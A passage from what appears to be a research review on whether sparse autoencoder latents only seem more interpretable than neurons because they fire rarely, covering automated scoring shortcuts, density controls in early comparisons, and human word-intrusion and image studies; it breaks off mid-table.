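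Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the embedding space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within one corpus are therefore likely to be close to each other, and so to have something in common, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent anything.

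This result complicates the idea that top examples favour rare units, because a random direction is about as dense as a unit can be, yet its top ten examples looked as meaningful as a neuron's. Top examples alone can fail to distinguish a unit with one meaning from a unit with none. When a test set combines top and random examples, the random half reveals some of that difference, but mainly for dense units, because rare units seldom fire on random examples.

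This kind of illusion should also be less likely in a unit that rarely fires, because the top examples make up more of its activity. On the Quora questions, the top ten sentences supply only 0.006% of a dense neuron's 164,246 values. For a latent with 100 firings, the top ten would be a tenth of the total. Nobody has repeated the annotation on units sorted by density, so this remains an inference. Even a latent whose top examples cover most of its firings could have a different meaning in a corpus that researchers did not search.

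### How explanations fare on weaker activations

Sampling test examples across the full range of activations can show how much the strongest examples leave out. EleutherAI divided the activating examples of GPT-2 latents into ten bands by strength and found that explanations fit the weaker bands less well. Bricken and colleagues had found the same pattern in their manual ratings. They suggested that a latent's direction might be slightly misaligned with the correct one, in which case strong activations would match the intended concept and weak ones would pick up other things.

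Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, measured the decline for both SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a model component's output from that component's input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. The team reused Paulo's earlier pipeline, testing each latent on 50 passages from across its activation range and 50 on which it was inactive. Accuracy fell towards the weaker end of the range for both, but faster for SAEs.

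Rarity probably doesn't explain that difference. In one comparison on the small model Pythia 160M, both dictionaries had 32,768 latents with 32 active on each token, so the mean density was about 0.1% in both. The transcoder's latents still averaged 78.7% on detection, against 70.2% for the SAE's. The team also found no significant difference between the two dictionaries' density distributions. A test restricted to the strongest activations would have shown a smaller gap.

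It is less clear whether the decline is steeper for rare latents or dense ones. EleutherAI reports that weak activations were a particular problem in coarser dictionaries, those with fewer latents. At the same L0, latents in a smaller dictionary fire more often on average. This weakly suggests that denser latents' scores drop more when a test includes their weak activations, and so that tests without weak activations favor dense latents. The evidence is weak because dictionaries of different sizes also differ in how narrow their latents are.

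Some recent studies still leave out weaker activations. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes all of its positive test examples from above the median activation. One of its latents fires on phrases such as "said in a statement". The explanation for this latent describes structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases and formal contextual markers. Read literally, that covers most English sentences, yet the explanation scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

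### Scores that need no explanation

How a pipeline selects and cuts its examples can also reveal the right answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) measured how well simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the meaning of the text do on public test sets.

One such giveaway comes from mixing top and random passages. Because the simulation score is a single correlation over the tokens of all passages, a scoring model can raise it in two ways: by predicting which passages have more activity overall, or by predicting which tokens within a passage are active. Chen separates the two with the identity

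r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r is the pooled correlation, η² is the share of the variance in real activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between real and predicted passage averages is r_b, and r_w is the correlation that remains after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens. The first term is the part of the score that comes from within passages, and the second is the part that comes from differences between them.

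Suppose a predictor assigns every token in a passage that passage's true average activation. It doesn't distinguish active tokens from inactive ones, so the first term is zero. Both r_b and η̂ equal 1, so the score is η. Chen calls this predictor the sequence-mean oracle and calculated its score for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues had published. The oracle averaged 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which had the explanations and made a prediction for every token.

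The oracle uses real activations, so no scoring model could copy it exactly, but a cruder rule achieves much of its score. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top passages first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere scores 0.227 and beats GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. A predictor can therefore outscore GPT-4 on this benchmark without identifying a single active token. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so the result does not show that GPT-4 used this shortcut. GPT-4 had some token-level skill, with an average r_w of 0.143.

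The split also matters when researchers compare scoring models. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers instead of writing text, on the same neurons and explanations. Jev's average score was 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's. Of that lead, 0.027 came from telling passages apart and only 0.010 from telling tokens apart within them.

Fuzzing tests have a different weakness because the position of the marked tokens can reveal the answer. Chen examined 1,001 past fuzzing runs stored by Neuronpedia, covering 500 random latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small. The pipeline had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around its strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of these passages. The pipeline marks the strongly active tokens in these passages, nearly always including the centre token, and marks arbitrary tokens in passages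 where the latent is inactive. Answering yes whenever the centre token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring using the explanations.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. In that version, the marks on inactive passages fall on the same few positions each time and almost never on the centre. If they fell at random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, just over half. A second rule, which counts marks and ignores their positions, scores 0.969 because inactive passages carry more marks than active ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average.

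Test examples in other pipelines also contain cues that give away the answer. In newer Neuronpedia runs on Gemma 2 2B, the passages are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule drops to 0.552. Counting marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, although this result covers only 12 latents. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive ones. Answering no whenever that position is marked scores 0.978.

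### Do the giveaways change which units score best?

A giveaway in the data would matter little for comparisons if scoring models ignored it, or if it raised every unit's score equally. Chen found few signs that language models relied on the centre position. In the first 50 latents, the centre rule gives the wrong answer on 16 items for each scoring model. The models accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages whose centre was unmarked, and rejected all five inactive passages whose centre was marked. But language models scored somewhat better on latents where counting marks works better. They could have used the count, or both the models and the counting rule could do better on latents that fire cleanly.

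Chen also directly tested the ranking of 49 latents, using criteria fixed in advance. Jev scored each latent on Neuronpedia's centred passages and again on 64-token passages cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. If centring had distorted the ranking, the scores on centred passages should have correlated more strongly with the success of a centre-only prediction than with the scores on the new passages. Instead, the rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre-only prediction and 0.73 with the new scores, though the interval for the difference included zero. Chen concluded that the geometry of the passages affects the scores, but that the test does not show that it reorders the latents.

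This does not show that the ranking is safe. The test used one scoring model and one SAE. When Chen applied the same criteria to artificial rankings, they detected no distortion until the position cue made up about 60% of the mixture, so a smaller distortion could go unnoticed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives another reason for caution. According to Chen, it found that the choice of corpus and the sampling of examples affected scores more than architecture did, and changed which latents scored highest.

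Jev's average score did fall, from 0.478 on centred passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 latents scored lower. The new passages were also longer and included more random text, so centring may not have caused the drop. The remaining score reflects real information in the explanations. When Chen shuffled the explanations among latents, Jev's average dropped to 0.013, and 0.285 of the original 0.331 came from telling tokens apart within passages.

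### Which of these effects should grow with rarity

Chen did not sort latents by density, so what follows is inference from the arithmetic.

The centre rule should work better for rarer units. Suppose a pipeline always marks the centre token in active 17-token passages and marks n random tokens in inactive ones. The rule is then wrong on n/17 of the inactive passages, so its balanced accuracy is 1 − n/34. With the observed average of 3.6 marks, that is 0.89, close to the 0.880 that Chen calculated for random positions. Neuronpedia's pipeline sets n to the average number of active tokens in an activating passage. A rare latent that fires on one token at a time therefore has n = 1, and the rule scores 0.97. For a unit that fires on 30% of tokens, n is about 6 and the rule scores 0.82. Such a unit would also be hard to test this way, because it would be inactive throughout only about one 17-token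 passage in 430.

The mark-counting rule should favor units that fire often over those that fire rarely. It works because the pipeline counts every active token when it decides how many marks to put on inactive passages, but in active passages it marks only tokens above 30% of the peak. If a unit fires on exactly one token per passage, both kinds of passage get one mark, so the count can't distinguish them. The counts differ for units with many weak activations around the peak, which tend to fire more often.

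How much a scoring model can gain by telling top passages from random ones depends on how clustered a unit's activations are, as well as how rare. Suppose an on-or-off unit is active on 10 of the 64 tokens in each top passage. If it is also active on a tenth of the tokens in random passages, the sequence-mean oracle scores 0.08. If it is inactive in random passages, as rare units nearly always are, the oracle scores 0.29. But if a rare latent fires on only one token in each top passage, the oracle scores just 0.09, because knowing which passage a token is in does little to identify the active token. The effect should be greatest for rare latents that stay on for long stretches, such as one that is active throughout court opinions. For these latents, a scoring model that has learned only to recognize legal text can get much of the available score.

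## What did the first comparisons with neurons and dense directions control for?

The claim that SAE latents are more interpretable than other units goes back to two papers from autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with four kinds of dense unit, using simulation scores. Bricken and colleagues compared latents only with neurons, but used both a human rater and a language model. Both teams knew that latents fire rarely and took some steps to account for it.

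### Latents against four baselines

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on Pythia-70M's residual stream, a list of 512 numbers that each of the model's six layers reads and adds to. For each layer, they trained an SAE with 1,024 latents and scored 150 of them. They also scored 150 units from each of four baselines: individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, principal components, and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which are chosen so that the distribution of their values is as unlike a bell curve as possible. They set negative baseline values to zero, so a typical baseline unit was active on roughly half of all tokens.

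The latents scored far higher than the baselines in the early layers, but the lead shrank with depth. In layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the latents were barely ahead. The team suggests that later latents may respond to more complex patterns, and that they are often best explained by their effects on the model's output, which simulation ignores. The decline is some evidence that rare firing alone doesn't produce high scores, since the latents are sparse in every layer and would otherwise have kept their lead. Rarity could still have helped in the early layers, because it hides the faults of explanations that are roughly right but too broad.

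Sampling error is unlikely to explain the early lead. The paper lists scores for five latents, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57. If that spread is typical, the average of 150 latents is accurate to within about 0.04 or 0.05.

The choice of units probably favored the principal components baseline. In preliminary experiments, the team scored the first units in each dictionary. Latents are in no meaningful order, but principal components are sorted by how much of the variance they capture. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, roughly the first 30 components tended to be highly interpretable, and the rest were no more interpretable than neurons. Those 30 would make up a fifth of a sample of the first 150, but only 1.5% of all the components. If the team chose units the same way for the paper, the comparison understated the latents' lead over a typical component.

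### Scoring top and random passages separately

The main scores came from top-and-random sets, on which over-broad explanations of rare units tend to score well. Cunningham and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and recalculated the scores on random passages alone. All the scores dropped considerably, but the latents still beat the baselines, most clearly in the early layers. They argue that this test is unfair to latents because a small random sample contains few of their strong activations.

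However, the team drew these passages at random only from those in which the unit's activation varied. Nearly any passage qualifies for a dense direction that is active on half of all tokens, but at most about 1.3% of 64-token passages qualify for the citation latent, which fires on one token in 5,000.

The rule has two opposite effects on a rare latent's score. It makes the test harder, because random passages that contain a citation are likely to be legal text, like the top passages, so the simulator can't do well just by recognising the topic. But it also raises the score by avoiding most of the false alarms that ordinary text would produce. The noisy scoring model from earlier catches 90% of firings and gives false alarms on 5% of silent tokens. For an on-or-off latent, its correlation is 0.43 if each passage contains one firing, but it would be 0.06 on ordinary text, where the citation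 latent fires on 0.02% of tokens.

Scoring top and random passages together can also favour dense units. In the preliminary experiments on layer 2, latents beat every baseline when the two kinds of passage were scored separately, but on the combined set their average was no higher than that of the residual stream's individual entries. Some of those entries stay high throughout certain passages, such as a passage made up largely of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" raises the correlation on the combined set by separating these passages from random ones, although it gives little information about which tokens within them have higher values.

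### Making the baselines sparse

An SAE latent differs from a principal component in its threshold as well as its direction. A component is active whenever its value is above zero, but the SAE's encoder subtracts a learned amount and then sets negative results to zero, so weak matches don't activate the latent. A latent might therefore score higher because the threshold removes noise, even if its direction is no better.

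To test this, Cunningham and colleagues made versions of PCA and ICA in which only K directions could be active on each token. They set K to the L0 of an SAE with 512 latents trained on the same layer. This removed at most a small fraction of the latents' advantage.

This is the closest either paper comes to controlling for density. PCA also gives 512 directions in this layer, so keeping K of them active matches the mean density of the 512-latent SAE, but not the densities of individual units. If the K largest values on each token stay active, the leading components will usually be among them, because their values vary most. Those components could stay active on a large share of tokens while the others almost never fire. If the team again scored the leading components, the scored units were still much denser than the latents. The main comparison also used SAEs with 1,024 latents, which have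 about half the mean density at the same L0.

The preliminary experiments included a cruder test on a layer of neurons. Adding a threshold to neurons and random directions raised their scores slightly at most. Removing the threshold from the latents had a larger effect. Without it, the latents still beat neurons and random directions on the top-and-random set, but their explanations became almost useless for predicting variation within random passages. The learned directions therefore seem to matter, and so does the threshold, at least on random passages, the part of the test closest to ordinary text. The size of the threshold's effect is uncertain because removing it also changes which passages are selected. Almost any passage qualifies without a threshold, so the team tested the two versions of each latent on different kinds of text.

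Later researchers have made neurons sparse and tried sparse dictionaries with random parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) report an interpretability score of 0.87 for partly random dictionaries and 0.90 for fully trained sparse autoencoders.

### One blinded rater

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model whose neurons never take negative values. The neurons were still dense, with an average of 46% of their activations above zero on the random examples in the automated test.

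Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without being told which intervals came from latents and which from neurons. The team had divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the unit as a whole and then judged how well each interval fitted it. The median interval for latents scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about what it represented. The team considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8.

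Sampling across the range prevents the simplest version of the illusion seen in BERT, where dense units looked meaningful because raters saw only their strongest activations. But the samples don't reflect how often a unit fires at each strength. If activations followed an exponential distribution, the lowest of the 11 steps would contain about 80% of the firings of a neuron active on 46% of 100 million tokens, and about 57% of those of a latent with a density of 0.0001. Each step gets equal weight, so the ratings over-represent strong activations for both kinds of unit. They do so more for neurons, which should have favored the neurons in the comparison.

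Two features of the study could have raised the latents' scores. The labels were hidden, but Jermyn, who had helped write the rubric, may often have been able to guess which units were neurons, because a neuron active on nearly half of all tokens looks different on the page from a latent active on one or two. The rubric also gives up to 3 points for how specific the interpretation is, which rewards narrowness. But even if every latent interval had received all 3 points, the median without them would still be 9 out of 11. Specificity cannot account for the gap, and a rater's expectations would have to be very strong to produce medians of 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

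The 412 ratings represent closer to 162 independent cases, because intervals from the same unit share an interpretation. With a gap this large, having only one rater matters more than the sample size, since that person's standard for a good hypothesis determined every score.

### Predictions on sixty examples

For the automated comparison, Claude 2, an Anthropic language model, wrote explanations from up to 49 examples per unit. It then predicted activations for 60 nine-token test examples. Thirty of these came from across the unit's activation range, ten were random, and twenty contained the unit's strongest tokens in other contexts.

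These twenty near misses test precision better than random text does. For a latent that fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, they show "the" in other kinds of writing, so the explanation "the word 'the'" produces false alarms. They are less useful when an explanation covers too broad a topic. For the citation latent, they might show "U.S." in a news story, where the explanation "legal text" correctly predicts no activity. The test would still lack court opinions without citations, where that explanation would wrongly predict activity.

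Bricken and colleagues scored the predictions with Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of their size. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons, and ordinary correlation gave almost the same result. The team gave constant predictions a score of zero, which seems fair because every unit had examples in which it fired, and excluding constant predictions would have removed some of the worst explanations from the averages.

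Claude sometimes failed to mark where its explanation ended, so the simulator received Claude's whole chain of reasoning, which could reveal more of the words that activate the unit. This happened for 19% of neurons and 13% of latents, so any benefit would have favored neurons. The team found no significant difference between the scores of long and short explanations.

A more serious concern is that the test contains far more firings than ordinary text. Thirty of the 60 examples were chosen because the unit fires in them, so at least 5.6% of the tokens are active. For a latent with a density of 0.0001, that is more than 500 times the natural rate. In an appendix, the team corrected for this by giving each token from a random example a weight of 1, and each token from an activation interval a weight of

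density × share of the unit's firings that fall in that interval.

After this correction, many latents scored close to zero, while neurons were less affected. Taken at face value, this reverses much of the evidence for latents. The team argues that the corrected score is unreliable for latents because nearly all its weight falls on random examples, where latents almost never fire. An explanation can then do well by predicting zero nearly everywhere, and even a small rate of false alarms ruins the score.

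A rough calculation supports the team's objection. The ten random examples contain 90 tokens, in which a latent with a density of 0.0001 fires 0.009 times on average. Suppose the latent is either on or off and fires once in each interval example. If Claude predicts every firing in the other examples correctly but has one false positive in the random examples, the weighted correlation falls from 1 to about 0.01. For a neuron active on 46% of tokens, one false positive among the same 90 tokens lowers the correlation only to about 0.98.

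A single error can lower a rare latent's corrected score almost without limit, while the uncorrected scores come from text in which the latent fires hundreds of times more often than it normally does. A fair comparison would need many more random tokens and a way to distinguish bad explanations from prediction mistakes.

The team reports typical densities between 0.001 and 0.000001. At those densities, at least 99.9% of the latents' activations on random examples should be zero, but only 88% were. Either these examples were unlike ordinary text, or the average includes some much denser latents.

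In the same appendix, latents from a copy of the language model with shuffled weights had a higher median automated score than those from the trained model, which is a reason to interpret high scores cautiously. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later found similar scores for trained and random models in many settings.

### Predicting output tokens

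Bricken and colleagues ran one comparison that does not depend on how often a unit fires. Each unit's direction makes some next tokens more likely and others less so, and in a one-layer model researchers can estimate these effects directly from the weights. Claude received its earlier explanation of the unit and 100 possible output tokens, and had to say which tokens would plausibly follow when the unit fired. Fifty were random, and the other fifty were among those the unit promotes most, excluding the top ten, which Claude had seen when it wrote the explanation.

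Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The medians were 74% and 53%, so the explanation of a typical neuron helped very little.

Like a balanced detection test, this one is lenient towards explanations that are too broad, but it is equally lenient for every unit. The number of correct tokens is always fifty, so a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens gets no arithmetical advantage over a neuron that fires on every second token. Narrowness could still help, because the tokens promoted by a latent for Arabic script are easier to describe than those promoted by a neuron with several meanings. The result therefore makes it hard to attribute the whole difference between latents and neurons to inflation, though it cannot show how much of the latents' lead on activations was inflated.

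### The rarest latents were missing

Neither team scored its rarest latents. Bricken and colleagues left out the 168 latents that never fired on 100 million tokens and the 292 ultralow-density latents. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of 50,000 passages. This excludes latents that fire on fewer than about one in 160,000 tokens, if each firing is in a different passage. The cut-off is higher for latents that fire several times in the same passage.

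Leaving out the ultralow-density latents should raise the average score for latents, because almost none of them are interpretable. The effect is small in this dictionary, where they make up 7% of the latents that fire at all. Including them with scores of zero would lower the mean by about 7% and lower the median to the score now at the 46th percentile.

In other dictionaries the effect could be much larger. Templeton, Batson and Henighan recall in a later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that most latents in very wide SAEs ended up in the ultralow-density cluster. In Neel Nanda's replication, more than half of the latents fell into a cluster with densities below 0.0001. If all of those scored zero, the median latent would score no better than the median neuron did in Jermyn's scoring. Cunningham and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied their method to layers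 of neurons. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might fire often enough to be scored.

Leaving these latents out is reasonable if they are training failures. However, Nanda found the same shared direction with different random seeds and took this as a sign that it reflects something real in the model. Either way, the published averages describe latents that are rare but not extremely rare.

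The table lists the main differences between latents and dense units, how each team handled them, and how any remaining differences would affect the latents' lead in interpretability scores.

| Difference | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues | Likely effect on the latents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Matched on average, for PCA and ICA only | Not matched; corrected weights in an appendix | Larger if explanations are too broad, smaller if predictions are noisy |
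| Threshold | Zero for baselines; K active directions for PCA and ICA | Zero for neurons, learned for latents | Larger |
| Test passages | Top passages, and random ones with some activity | Whole range, near misses and random text | Uncertain |
| Choice of units | Rarest skipped; possibly the leading principal components | Dead and ultralow-density latents excluded | Larger from the exclusions, smaller against PCA |
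| Number of units | 150 per method in each layer | 162 in the human study | More noise, no clear direction |
| Rater's expectations | No human scores | Labels hidden, density visible | Larger |

### Rarity within the dictionaries

Comparing latents with each other avoids many of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues correlated latents' scores with several properties of their activations, including skew, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are. Both rise steeply as a unit fires less often. For a unit that is either on or off, skew is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the unit's density. This gives 0.9 at a density of 0.3 and 32 at 0.001.

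The correlations with score were weak. The text gives 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis, while the table gives 0.20 and 0.15. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Skew and kurtosis also depend on how strongly a unit fires, and a few extreme values can distort a correlation, so the link between score and how often a unit fires could be stronger or weaker than these correlations.

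The team's explanation doesn't depend on inflated scores. Interference from many other features should add up to roughly a bell curve, so a direction that follows a real feature should stand out for its heavy tails. This would also explain why ICA was the best of the baselines. But a scoring method that favoured rarely firing units would produce the same ranking, since ICA selects for heavy tails too.

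Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is another rough check. Cunningham and colleagues found similar average scores across sizes, including dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions. Unless L0 grew in proportion to dictionary size, the latents in the larger dictionaries fired less often but did not score higher.

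## Do human raters favour rare, narrow units?

Language models did the scoring in nearly every comparison of latents with other units so far. The exception is one researcher's blinded ratings in Bricken and colleagues' work. People may judge differently, but they still depend on the examples someone has chosen for them.

The choice of examples shown to raters could favour rare units in at least three ways. Raters mostly see strong activations, so they may never see the weak ones that fit a description badly. A unit that fires on a single word looks coherent because the same word stands out in every example. Raters also seldom see text where a description applies but the unit doesn't fire, such as a court opinion without citations when a unit described as firing on court opinions fires only on citations.

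Strongly activating examples make dense units look more interpretable than they are too, as the annotations of BERT showed. The other two problems depend more on a unit being narrow or rare.

### Finding the odd word out

Researchers used human judges to compare sparse and dense units well before they trained SAEs on language models. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word in a vocabulary as a list of, say, 300 numbers. In this work, a dimension's density is the fraction of words in the vocabulary that have a non-zero value on it, not the fraction of tokens in running text.

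The usual test is word intrusion, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models. A judge sees the four words with the highest values on one dimension, mixed with an intruder, and tries to pick out the intruder. The intruder comes from the bottom half of that dimension's ranking and must also rank in the top tenth of some other dimension. One question listed "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" was the intruder. A judge who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time.

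Murphy and colleagues used the word intrusion test on sparse embeddings in 2012, and later work cites them for the finding that sparsity makes dimensions more interpretable. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues converted four dense embeddings into longer vectors that were more than 90% zeros. Three judges found the intruder 57% of the time for dense dimensions and 71% for sparse ones. Each condition had only 100 questions, so sampling error could account for several points of the gap. The team tested the dimensions with the highest variance, which probably left out the rarest ones.

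In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test of an early sparse autoencoder for word embeddings. They drew 300 dimensions from each set of vectors, gave each question to three crowd workers and took the majority answer.

| Starting embedding | Original dense vectors | Sparse vectors by the method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
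| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

Sparsity alone can't explain these results, because one sparse method barely beat the dense GloVe vectors while the other, SPINE, tripled their score. SPINE's dimensions were not obviously active on fewer words, either. Its training target allowed each dimension to be active on roughly 15% of words, while Faruqui's team had tuned their method to leave at least 90% of values at zero, though the actual densities may have differed from these targets. Tuning may explain part of SPINE's lead, because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings with an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words go together, which is close to what the judges were assessing.

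Dense dimensions can also become more interpretable without becoming sparse. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), three annotators identified the intruder word more often for ICA components than for the original word2vec dimensions. But ICA selects for heavy tails, so the top words of its components may stand out more.

Word intrusion gives no advantage to a unit tied to one word. Subramanian and colleagues say that having one dimension for each word in the vocabulary would be highly interpretable, but such dimensions would do terribly on the word intrusion test. Only one word would have a non-zero value on each dimension, so the other three "top" words would be arbitrary, and the judge would see five unrelated words.

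The test shows the judge only four of a dimension's active words, and a dimension active on 15% of SPINE's 15,000 training words has 2,250. It also gives little guidance about latents that fire on one token in a thousand, because even the sparse dimensions fired far more often than that.

### Matching images to units

Studies of vision models come closer to asking people for predictions. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine image models with more than 1,900 crowd workers. Workers saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then had to pick which of two new images, one from each extreme, activates the unit more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

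The team also checked whether sparser units were easier for people, reasoning that a unit sensitive to one particular feature might be easier to understand. Most of the units were channels, which apply the same detector at every position in an image. The team measured the share of positions where a channel had no positive value, and the share of images where it had none anywhere. Neither measure correlated more than weakly with human accuracy.

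This is fairly direct evidence against a strong preference for rare units, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, because with about 84 units per model, a correlation below roughly 0.21 would not be statistically significant. Channels are also not trained to fire rarely, so few are likely to be as rare as a typical SAE latent.

The 80% figure depends on using extreme images. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with new images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and units that had been easy did not reliably stay easy. The pattern for SAE latents is somewhat more encouraging in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), where the latents with the highest accuracy kept it on weaker activations, while accuracy for the rest fell more steeply.

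The harder version of the image task would be unfair to rare latents. If a latent is active in only 0.5% of images, its activation at the 99th percentile is zero, so neither new image activates it and people can only guess. To avoid this, researchers would have to take percentiles among only the images that activate the latent.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the workers with a model of image similarity. The model's scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy across units, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. Tests on a further 236 participants confirmed the model's predictions of which units would be easiest and hardest.

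Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) then scored SAEs trained with increasing sparsity penalties on one layer of an image model, ResNet-50. The layer's own units averaged 0.854. As L0 fell from 233 to 99, the latents' average rose from 0.892 to 0.916, but cutting L0 further, to 35, raised it only to 0.918. The dictionaries were all ten times as large as the layer, so that last cut reduced mean density by almost two thirds. These are machine scores, and the human check covered ordinary units, but there is no sign in them that latents keep looking more interpretable as they get rarer.

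### Removing the shortcuts

A narrow unit can make the image task trivial. If a unit responds to fish scales, the images that activate it most show fish and those that activate it least might show dogs, so a participant can pick the fish without noticing the scales. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this shortcut in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They compared neurons with directions from non-negative matrix factorisation, which also learns a dictionary that tends to be sparse.

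Across three experiments with 481 participants, people did better with dictionary directions than with neurons. In the first, on ResNet-50, they scored 83.5% with directions and 78.8% with neurons. In the second, the team chose the inactive images from the same or related categories as the active ones, so that fish, for example, appeared on both sides. If the lead came from category shortcuts, it should have shrunk, but it grew, to 85.1% against 76.2%. The team says this control was only partly successful, however. On another model, VGG16, the scores were 81.5% and 77.1%.

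In the control, people also see some of the cases that rating studies usually leave out, where a broad description such as "fish" applies but the unit does not fire. The comparison still favoured narrow units, however. For each neuron, the team took the 300 images that activated it most strongly, learned ten directions from them and kept the one that was most often the strongest. This should isolate one of the things the neuron responds to. The team checked that directions and neurons had similar influence on the model's output, but did not match them on how often they fired.

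Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another shortcut. They replaced a unit's strongest images with images from the middle of its range, which reveal little about what it responds to. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the inactive examples. This advantage might also vary with density, but they did not test this.

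In their new task, participants see a latent's top images, with heat maps showing where it is active, and click where they expect it to be active in a new image, so there is no wrong image to rule out. The analysis covered 377 participants across this task and a second one, in which people described latents in words.

Five of the six SAEs in the study had 7,680 latents, with 38 active on each image patch, so their mean density was 0.5%. Their median click scores ranged from 71 to 86, where chance is 50, so SAEs with the same mean density can differ greatly in interpretability. The latents tested may not have been equally rare, though, because the team chose those most important to each model's predictions and excluded any active on more than 10% of patches.

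The scores correlated much more strongly with how concentrated a latent's activity was within an image (0.91 across the six models). That correlation is based on only six data points, and the 2023 study found no reliable link between a unit's local contrast and human accuracy.

People's confidence predicted their accuracy poorly. Latents from one model, DINOv2, received the highest confidence ratings and the lowest click scores. This is a problem for studies that rely only on ratings of how interpretable a unit looks.

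### Rating the latents of language models

Human studies of language-model latents have mostly asked raters for their impressions of how interpretable a unit is. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) recruited raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. The raters saw the tokens that activated a unit most strongly, and the output tokens whose probabilities changed most when the unit was switched off. They then described the unit and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100.

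Raters scored latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons. For a latent that fires on one word, the list of top tokens may just repeat that word, so showing raters this list does little to stop them from favouring narrow units. Raters also scored each unit's semantic complexity, which could help separate simple units from interpretable ones.

One result does not fit the idea that raters simply prefer rare latents. Raters gave higher scores to latents that belonged to circuits, which are groups of units that together produce a particular behaviour, than to latents chosen at random. A latent is only included in a circuit if it fires on the examples used to find that circuit, so the rarest latents are unlikely to be included. But circuit latents also have clear effects on the output, and the raters saw those effects, which may explain the higher scores.

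*Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent is active only above a learned threshold. It compared them with TopK SAEs and with Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Each rater judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, in random order and without knowing its source, and each SAE received five ratings in total. All three types received similar ratings.

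The researchers chose these SAEs by L0, so they accounted for the sparsity of whole dictionaries but not of individual latents. Five ratings per SAE are far too few to show whether the rarer latents got better ratings.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced gated SAEs. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, the paper found no statistically significant advantage in interpretability over ordinary SAEs, because the cost of human ratings limited the evaluation.

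Asking people to predict activations takes even longer. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recruited 21 participants to name the concept behind a vision latent from five top images and then predict low, medium or high activation. They needed 25 minutes on average for two latents, one for bare branches and one for bodies of water. At that pace, 100 latents would take each person about 21 hours.

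### What each design rules out

The main comparisons differ in which advantages they leave open to rare or narrow units.

| Study | Includes weaker activations? | Prevents one-word or one-category units from looking coherent too easily? | Shows cases where a description applies but the unit is silent? | Treatment of density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues; Subramanian and colleagues | No | Yes, the top words all differ | No | Sparse against dense, unmatched |
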